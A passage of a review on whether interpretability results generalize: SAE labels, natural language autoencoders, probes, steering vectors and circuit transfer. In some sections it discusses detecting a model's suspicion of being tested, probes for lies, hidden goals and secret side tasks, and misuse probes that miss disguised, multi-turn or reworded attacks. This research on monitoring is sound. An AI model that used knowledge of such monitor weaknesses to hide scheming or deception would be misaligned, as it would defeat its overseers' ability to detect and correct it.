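Rewording a label made little difference, but drawing new excerpts changed each feature's score almost completely. With either method, the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. This change was not visible in the average scores. Pythia's mean detection score, for example, stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four corpora.

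van der Ben and colleagues conclude that such choices affect scores more than the type of SAE does. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE type for less than 7%. The comparison has limits, since they tested only three types of SAE, and a feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may really behave differently there. That can't explain the effect of redrawing excerpts from one corpus, though. This is sampling noise, and it should shrink if each score rests on more excerpts.

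### Where the feature fires hardest

A related problem affects measurements of how much a feature matters. Researchers often ablate a feature and record how much the model's prediction changes. Since a feature may fire on hundreds of tokens, they usually measure this at the token where it fires most strongly. But Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the SAE.

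Noël trained six SAEs from the same random initialization, varying one training choice, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. On a corpus of 384 sequences, only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B activated most strongly on the same token as their counterpart in another SAE, compared with 3.5% by chance. On a quarter of the corpus, 18.1% did. Agreement was less likely with more text because there were more tokens to choose from.

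Disagreement between SAEs about particular features made up 7.6% of the variance in measured effects. That share fell to almost nothing when Noël measured all six at the same tokens, which is an easy fix. In Gemma-3-1B, the share fell from 11.9% to 2.4%.

In this experiment, Noël studied the effects of features rather than their labels. For each feature, Noël compared the few tokens that each SAE ranked highest, and the average Jaccard overlap between two SAEs was only 0.14. Labellers also choose their excerpts by the highest-ranked tokens, so two labellers could read mostly different excerpts for nearly the same feature.

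### New seeds and random networks

Noël gave the six SAEs the same starting values because SAEs that start from different values learn different features. Paulo and Belrose, whom Noël cites, found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds, but otherwise identical, shared only about 30% of their features.

A feature can have an accurate label even if another training run would not have produced it. But like the choice of training text, variation between seeds weakens claims that a feature is absent, because another seed might produce a feature that the first SAE lacks, and most studies use only one seed.

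Noël cites two more results that raise doubts about what label scores measure. Heap and colleagues found that automated scores don't separate SAEs trained on a real language model from those trained on a network with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random, frozen components matched fully trained ones on several measures, including a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

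A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on a single word, and a labeller can describe it accurately. A high score shows that the label fits the feature, but the feature may not reflect anything the model learned. To show that it does, researchers need to run the same procedure on a random network and report the difference.

### Tools that translate activations into text

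Newer tools describe an activation directly in words instead of as a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. These natural language autoencoders (NLAs) recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

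An explanation can reconstruct an activation well even if some of its statements are false. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in the explanations from one published NLA, one at a time, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for about 2% of them, which is a lower bound because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be about 7%. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the score mostly reflects the gist of the text.

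*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a language model that read only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. A claim the text doesn't support could still be true of the model, which might be representing something the text never mentions. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls such claims implausible instead of false.

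Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes. In their tests, claims were true more often when they were general rather than specific, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

The opposite problem is that a tool can be right for the wrong reason. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. A good test needs an answer that isn't in the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Activation Oracles*, using a model trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it.

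*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents the broadest set of such tests so far, for NLAs of the language model Qwen3-8B.

| What the explanation should reveal | Inputs |
|---|---|
| A blogger's age group | 901 posts, 8 activations each |
| When someone wrote a book | 996 excerpts, 4 activations each |
| A writer's native language | 849 essays, 5 activations each |
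| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | 438 errors it caused, 438 it didn't |
| A secret word | 20 models, 100 prompts each |
| A plausible method for solving a maths problem | 4,913 problems |
| True statements about the text | 1,000 documents |

These samples are much larger than the ten excerpts used for a GPT-4 label. On the first three tests, Qwen3-8B guessed better from the explanations than from the text itself for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The explanations therefore revealed information that the model had but didn't use when asked directly.

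Scores on the hint test, however, stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised them. Scores for book dates and maths methods rose at first and then fell, even while reconstruction kept improving. The results of a test of whether explanations reveal that the model has made something up varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare versions.

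No test set can settle what a model privately represents, such as whether it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 by drawing 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and generating an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as positive if an automated grader found suspicion in any of its 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

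A transcript counts as positive if the grader flags any of its 50 explanations, so even a small error rate matters. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in 100, and errors were independent, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of transcripts that should be negative would be positive. The hand-graded sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 1%. Transcripts from ordinary coding work provide better evidence against frequent false positives. Only two of 50 were positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. By comparison, more than 5% of transcripts were positive in ten of 16 evaluations.

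Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made evaluation prompts more realistic, and the measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations. In a blackmail scenario, though, the method detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand seldom came from the relevant passage. The researchers therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often the model is suspicious.

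### Wider samples and causal tests

Sampling across all activation strengths solves the problem in the coffee example. Researchers could sort the 10,000 firings into ten equal bands by strength and read 20 excerpts from each. They would find that the label fits every excerpt from the top band but only about a third of those from the other nine, which gives a precision of about (100% + 9 × 33%) ÷ 10 = 40%. This requires reading 200 excerpts instead of 20.

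One reason to concentrate on a feature's strongest firings is that weak ones add less to the model's activations, so a label that fits the strong firings may describe most of what the feature does. But researchers at Anthropic, whom Ronge and colleagues quote, have acknowledged that features may have extra meanings at low activations. An alarm with a low threshold would also go off on those weak firings.

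Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, the only one of these remedies that could have caught the problem with neuron 221. A label that holds in one corpus but fails in another may still be useful if it includes the kind of text it applies to.

Causal tests check whether the model uses the feature, which no amount of reading can show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an NLA explanation suggesting that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit", edited it to describe a mouse, and converted the difference into a steering vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave odd numbers more often. These results are good evidence that the explanations captured something the model was using, but each experiment used a single prompt,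 and causal tests need varied inputs as much as labels do.

The main obstacle is the amount of work. The SAEs that Ronge and colleagues used have about 32,000 features for each of Llama's 32 layers, or roughly a million in total. Reading 200 excerpts per feature would mean reading about 200 million, not counting recall tests or a second corpus. That is a lot even for automated labellers, but a team that relies on a dozen features can check each of them properly.

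## Do probes and steering vectors keep working on new kinds of input?

Researchers label an SAE's features after training it, but with probes and steering vectors they choose the property first. They collect examples with and without that property, such as true and false statements, and look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups.

To train a linear probe, researchers run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over all tokens. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the weights so that examples with the property the probe should detect score high and the others score low. Researchers usually measure success by AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. AUROC is 0.5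 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A steering vector usually comes from pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest:

steering vector = average of (activations with the behaviour − activations without it).

Researchers then add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs. Both methods pick up whatever differs between the two groups of examples, which may include wording, length or topic.

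### A perfect probe that fails

Suppose researchers want to detect harmful requests. They collect 100 harmful ones, all worded as commands, and 100 harmless ones, all worded as questions. Suppose also that the activations contain a harm direction, with a value of +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and a wording direction, with a value of +3 for commands and −3 for questions. The group averages differ by 2 in harm and 6 in wording. A simple probe uses these differences as its weights:

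score = 2 × harm + 6 × wording.

With a threshold of zero, the probe correctly classifies all 200 prompts and every prompt in a test set from the same source. Suppose users word half of their harmful requests and half of their harmless ones as commands.

| Request | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful command | 2 + 18 = 20 | Harmful (right) |
| Harmful question | 2 − 18 = −16 | Harmless (wrong) |
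| Harmless command | −2 + 18 = 16 | Harmful (wrong) |
| Harmless question | −2 − 18 = −20 | Harmless (right) |

The probe's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Used as a steering vector, the same direction would change wording three times as much as harm. Adding another 10,000 harmful commands and harmless questions would not change the weights, but adding 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless commands would fix the probe, because the harmful and harmless groups would then have the same average wording and the wording weight would drop to zero.

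### Steering works on some inputs and backfires on others

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of steering vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, most with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour or personality, and computed each vector from 40% of the questions. They then added the vector at seven strengths and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed. An input's steerability is the slope of preference against strength, and a negative slope means that steering made the model favour the target answer less.

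In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. An average can hide this. If the slope is +2 for 55% of inputs and −1 for the other 45%, the average is still +0.65.

Part of the problem was whether the target answer was labeled A or B. The researchers had randomized the letter, so it couldn't dominate the vector as wording did in the invented example. But many vectors still worked much better for one target letter than the other, and the better letter depended on the dataset. Balanced training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector will work equally well on every kind of input.

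The vectors transferred better to new prompts. Tan and colleagues applied them after adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions were mostly easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. But the effect was weaker on average, and transfer tended to be worse when the instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This is a practical problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

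Computing the vectors from more pairs probably wouldn't have helped much. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 such datasets with Llama-2-7B. For most of them, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, where 1 means the same direction. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which inflates the figure a little. Some behaviours were still much harder to steer than others.

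A little arithmetic shows how a vector can be stable and still unreliable. Suppose each pair's difference is a shared vector plus independent noise that is r times as long. The average over n pairs then has a cosine similarity with the shared vector of about

1 ÷ √(1 + r² ÷ n).

If r is 3, a single pair has a similarity of only 0.32, but the average of 150 pairs reaches 0.97. The average is precise even though the individual pairs point in very different directions. Braun found that agreement in direction between the pairs was a good predictor of steering success. Steering was also more reliable when the vector clearly separated examples with the behaviour from those without it. Anyone with a steering vector can check both before using it.

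The best-known success is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector could make chat models refuse requests, and the result held across many models. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless list the study among those whose wording overstates their evidence. They point out that inducing refusal on the tested prompts doesn't identify the refusal mechanism or show that the result extends to new jailbreaks.

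### Information that steering couldn't use

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether a good probe, which shows where the model keeps the relevant information, also leads to good steering. They used 400 patient messages from medical triage, of which 144 described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.98.

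The researchers then tried to correct the missed hazards. Two methods added a steering vector, computed by subtracting the average activations on missed hazards from those on detected ones. A third amplified SAE features associated with hazards. A fourth used a different model, Steerling-8B, which is built around 33,732 labelled concepts that users can turn up or down. The table shows the best result the researchers highlighted for each method.

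| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steering vector, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |

In Steerling-8B, changing random concepts worked about as well as changing the relevant ones. The steering vectors helped only at high strengths. At the standard strength, the layer 23 vector corrected five cases and made five correct ones wrong. Even the better results may overstate how well the vectors work, because the researchers computed the vectors from the same cases they tested them on.

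Basu and colleagues exaggerate when they report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior. They subtract the 45% of hazards detected from an AUROC of 98%, but these are different measures. The 45% is also too low, because the keyword search that classified the model's answers missed many warnings. A refined search raised it to 73%.

The probe's score may be inflated too. Half of the messages were written by a physician for the study, and 66% of those described hazards. The other half came from real patients, and only 6% of those did. A probe that recognized nothing but the source would have an AUROC of

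(132 ÷ 144 + 188 ÷ 256) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83.

The actual probe did better, so it must have detected something more, but a fair test would score it within each source. The SAE result is also weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the researchers trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that information can be easy to read from activations without being easy to use for control. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. It reports a direction that distinguished true from false statements across many domains, but steering along it made the model slightly worse at choosing correct answers. Steering along directions specific to one domain worked better.

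Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate check that sends doubtful cases to a person. That avoids the steering problem, but the probe has to work on whatever messages arrive.

### Probes for truth and lies

Researchers disagree about whether models represent truth in one general way. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on seven tasks failed to transfer between them, and the probes' directions were largely perpendicular. Ying and colleagues reply that a failed transfer shows only that training did not find a shared direction, and that one may still exist.

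Probes for Llama-3.3-70B were trained on about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds of truth, such as logical and empirical, and 4,000 for ethics. They reached an AUROC above 0.95 within each kind and transferred well between kinds. On sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, their AUROC was only about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction.

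A probe trained on all of these domains together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists. But every domain in that test was also in the training data, so we can't infer from this result how the probe would do on a kind of lie that nobody thought to include.

Whether a probe keeps working on new kinds of input depends on the model as well as the data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones, such as "The sky is not green". They failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Results from small, old models may therefore underestimate how well probes handle negation in larger, newer ones.

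In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the confound instead of adding new domains. They trained probes to detect whether a model had answered a trivia question correctly. With ordinary labels, a probe can learn, for example, that wrong answers tend to be longer. They instead added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. They balanced the data so that the word was right half of the time for both long and short answers, which means length alone can't predict the label.

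All the probes learned from the same 20,000 questions in one dataset, TriviaQA. Each cell gives AUROC with ordinary labels, then with balanced ones.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.57 |

Probes trained on balanced labels did better in five of the six tests on new datasets. On the familiar TriviaQA questions, ordinary labels had worked better for Gemma and Llama, so someone who tested only on TriviaQA would have chosen the worse probe for those two models. But the two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Scores of 0.57 to 0.74 are too low for most practical uses.

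According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the standard detectors in an earlier benchmark often failed when the transcript didn't reveal the lie. Later probes did much better in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The best probe told the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

### Harmful requests, short and long

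Confounds like the one in the invented example also occur in real data on harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes relied on the phrasing of instructions and on trigger words common in harmful prompts. In one set of results, probe accuracy was at least 99% on four collections of harmful requests but fell to 18–37% on versions that controlled for these patterns.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a company that uses probes on real traffic. The team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 prompts, nearly all short. They then tested the probes on long inputs, where a request might accompany several code repositories. Harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

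| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaging all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

The linear probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. If 100 tokens of an attack each score +10 and 900,000 tokens of code each score −1, the average is still about −1. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but this wasn't enough. Using only the highest-scoring tokens catches every long attack, but any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a harmless input could then set off a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging scores within windows of ten tokens and taking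 the highest average. This worked nearly as well as training on long inputs, which cost 22 times as much.

No single design was best for every change. The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of requests disguised to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 14% and 21% respectively, so these inputs are hard for other monitors too. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

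### More examples, or more kinds of examples?

Adding training examples of one kind of input mostly improves performance on that kind. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than one per spam email, raised AUROC on emails by an average of 0.045 for the five best probes. On text messages, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by three percentage points.

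Synthetic examples had a similar limit. Using a language model to double the number of spam emails helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using it to multiply the number by ten or twenty made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the language model's style.

Adding new kinds of examples has worked better. Training on all domains fixed the truth probes, and training on long inputs fixed the attention probe for Gemini. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes trained on one task failed on others but improved after training on more than 40 datasets. New examples help when they break the link between the property and its confounds. Bhandari and colleagues did this by balancing the labels, without adding a new topic.

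More examples can still help once the data are varied. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false. They tested the probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a side task, a setting absent from the training data. Performance rose with the number of transcripts, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The training sets of different sizes all drew equally on the 28 sources, so the comparison shows the effect of adding examples without adding variety. Varying the number of sources while keeping the number of transcripts constant would show how much variety contributes.

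SAEs might offer another way to avoid confounds, because a probe could use only features with relevant labels. There is little evidence yet that this helps with new kinds of input. Tyagi and Heimersheim included probes on 1,024 SAE features, but their averages pool the best probes of every type, so they don't show how the SAE probes did on their own. They also chose the features by how strongly each one differed between spam and ordinary email, which could also have picked features for confounds.

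A small labelled sample from the new setting also helps in choosing between probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on simple facts, then picked the best one using 50 examples from each of three deception datasets. Because the selection used those datasets, results on them don't show how well a probe would do in a completely unfamiliar setting.

### Setting a threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a threshold will work. If every score rises by two points on a new kind of input, AUROC doesn't change, but an alarm with a fixed threshold may go off constantly.

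Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of error rates on a validation set. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. They validated on general traffic and tested on coding traffic, so the test included a kind of input that the threshold hadn't been tuned for.

The weight given to missed attacks has a large effect on error rates. The researchers first set it to 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. For the windowed probe, the change cut missed short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and missed long attacks from 10% to 3%, but raised false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

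Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks, and all of them are short. With a weight of 1, the probe would catch about 83 attacks and raise 2,100 false alarms. With a weight of 5, it would catch about 91 and raise 7,000. The better choice depends on what an alarm does. If a person has to read each flagged request, 7,000 false alarms may be too many, but if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, catching eight more attacks may justify them.

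A developer can therefore work out a false alarm rate from the number of alarms the next step can handle. They should then set the threshold using harmless traffic of the kind the probe will be used on, and check it separately on long inputs, conversations and any other common format. This is easy because harmless traffic is usually plentiful. Estimating how many attacks the threshold misses requires labelled attacks in each format, which are much scarcer. The developer needs to repeat both checks when the traffic or the model changes.

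A single threshold also forces a decision on requests where the probe's score is inconclusive. Kramár and colleagues got better results with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower one pass, those that score above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

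## Does a finding in one model hold in another?

Testing a finding in one model on more kinds of input only provides evidence about that model. To extend the finding to other models, researchers have to treat the models they studied as a sample, and Trott points out that nobody has defined the population. It could be every model with the same design and training data, every language model in use, or every model that someone could build. The available models don't represent the larger populations well, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. Trott compares this to cognitive science, where English speakers from Western countries have long been overrepresented.

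### Five ways for mechanisms to match

An attention head's number in one model can't identify the matching head in another, so Trott proposes five other ways two models' mechanisms could correspond. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, match across models in at least four of these ways.

| What matches | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | Models of many sizes have heads that do this job |
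| Timing in training | These heads form after a few billion tokens |
| Position | They tend to be at a similar relative depth |
| Relation to other parts | They rely on a head that attends to the previous token |
| Place in weight space | Heads with the same job might have similar weights |

The last row is hypothetical, and Trott knows of no test of it for induction heads (*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*). Trott also counts a shared geometry in the activations as this kind of match. For example, small transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, represent numbers as points on circles, according to earlier work described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

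According to Trott, two circuits need only match in function to count as doing the same thing. Other kinds of match help researchers predict where and when to look for a mechanism in a new model.

### Thirty-six versions of Pythia

Trott tested timing and position on a simple kind of head, one that attends to the previous token. Pythia suits this because its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and repeated some training runs with different random seeds. Trott used nine seeds of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott ran each model on ten English stories and gave every head a score:

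score = average attention from each token to the token before it.

In all four sizes, the highest head score began to rise sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

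The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and the layer varied more between model sizes than between seeds.

This is good evidence that timing is more predictable than position in Pythia. But the step count roughly doubles from one early checkpoint to the next, so the checkpoints show the timing only to within a factor of about two. All 36 models were also trained on the same data, so another family might have a different schedule. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the output. And with only nine seeds, a mechanism that appears in all nine could still have a true rate as low as 72% (at 95% confidence).

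### The same steps with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested whether a whole algorithm recurs from one model to another. They searched Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout training on 300 billion tokens, for the circuits behind four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, subject–verb agreement and choosing a pronoun to match a name.

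For IOI, they checked three steps of the algorithm known from GPT-2 small: detecting a repeated name, turning attention away from it, and raising or lowering the names' logits. For the last step, they ablated the heads that carry it out and divided the effect by that of ablating every head that feeds the output directly. This ratio stayed above 70% in models with at least 160 million parameters, and the ratios for the other steps were generally above 50%. None of the ratios changed dramatically once the circuit had formed.

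The heads did change. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still performed the task well. A monitor that relied on the first head would have failed a tenth of the way through training, with no change in the model's behaviour to reveal it.

Some details also differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate token heads, while the larger ones did. Some heads lower the logit of the names they attend to. These heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mostly suppressed the wrong name. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. Their circuits also changed less during training, although Méloux and colleagues found that larger models' circuits were less stable when the prompts changed.

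The results support the claim that Pythia models of different sizes solve standard IOI prompts in broadly the same way. The results don't rule out other mechanisms, because Tigges and colleagues looked for steps they already knew about, and ratios of 50% to 70% leave room for others. The study also used only 70 ordinary IOI prompts, so it can't show what Pythia does when both names repeat, the case where the explanation of GPT-2 small fell short.

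### Newer families

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran one experiment on three more recent models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each question required two steps. For example, one required the model to get from *The Lion King* to Simba, and then from Simba to the right answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, whose answer in this example was Simba.

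The models then began their answer with the intermediate step in 9 of 11, 9 of 11 and 8 of 10 cases. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect. On the *Lion King* question, switching the answer took at least four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. So the effect recurred in all three families, but with different numbers of neurons. Yavuz also chose the neurons separately for each question and model, so no particular set was shown to generalize. Activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer, so the neurons carry more than the intermediate step.

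*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a larger difference between model families. Venkatesh ablated attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The table compares two models of similar size.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 heads | 1 head |
| Repeating a sequence | 22 heads | 6 heads |
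| Recalling facts | 50 heads | 1 head |

A model's size mattered less than its family. For example, six ablations were also enough for sequence repetition in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't. In this design, several heads share the components that determine what they copy.

The conclusion that Qwen's circuits are simpler is doubtful. Disabling one shared component affects every head that uses it (six in Qwen2.5-1.5B). In the two larger Qwen models, the critical component for both IOI and facts was in the first layer, so it may supply something that many tasks need. Yavuz found an example of this in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions had almost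 no effect. The neurons seemed to provide a nearly constant signal unrelated to any particular city. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the attention design.

If circuits in models of different sizes correspond, a small model's circuit should help predict a larger one's. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a mapping from the importance scores of one model's parts to those of another's. They scored the mappings by average faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. For transfer from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the 3-billion-parameter one, random mappings scored 0.25 and mappings trained on other tasks averaged 0.44.

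A standard search on the larger model averaged only 0.38. It scored between 0.25 and 0.28 on IOI, addition and subtraction, barely better than random, so it was a weak baseline on those tasks. Scrambling the small model's scores still gave 0.40 on easy science questions, compared with 0.47 for the intact scores, so much of the success on that task didn't depend on the small model's circuit. Transfer was weaker between models that differed more in size, and in Qwen-2.5. The small model provides some useful information, but it can't replace a test on the larger one.

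### A replication with new models and new prompts

Few replications have changed both the model and the prompts. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) changed both in replicating a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues. The original study used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which the model can complete with "Apple" by recalling the fact or "Google" by copying the false statement. Ortu and colleagues reported that a few attention heads largely determine which answer the model gives, mainly by promoting or suppressing copying.

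The original study was supposed to use only facts that the model knew, but when Dotsinski and colleagues replicated it, they found that GPT-2 small's top answer was right for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. After correcting the data, they confirmed the role of the specialized heads in both original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

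Llama 3.1 8B also showed competition between recall and copying, but its heads were much less specialized. Boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer, or disabling the one that most favoured the false answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama is about the same size as Pythia 6.9B, so size alone can't explain the difference. Llama may have specialized heads that the method missed. The researchers looked for heads that affect the output directly, using a technique called the logit lens, which may be less reliable on some models.

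New prompts changed the results even within GPT-2 small. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" reduced the share of true answers after the intervention from 46% to 31%. Turning the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") raised the share to 50% with no intervention, apparently because the model could no longer complete a repeated sentence. Boosting the two heads then raised it to 94% excluding prompts where the model gave neither answer, but to only 64% across all 4,329 prompts.

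The topic mattered too. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and in many of them the model had to name the maker of a product whose name already included the company, such as the Nintendo DS Lite. This explains why the original study found that the model's recall relied on the subject of the sentence. On topics such as entertainment and law, the subject of the sentence had little effect, and most answers were still false after boosting the same two heads.

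The competition was therefore also found in a new model and with new prompts. The small set of decisive heads was also found in Pythia but not clearly in Llama, and in GPT-2 small the influence of these heads depended on the prompt's wording and topic.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Replication also does not always settle what a mechanism is. The clearest example is small networks that learn to combine permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are only 14,400 pairs, and researchers can test every one.

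Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. For inputs a and b, the network would then score each possible answer c by

score = trace(matrix of a × matrix of b × inverse matrix of c),

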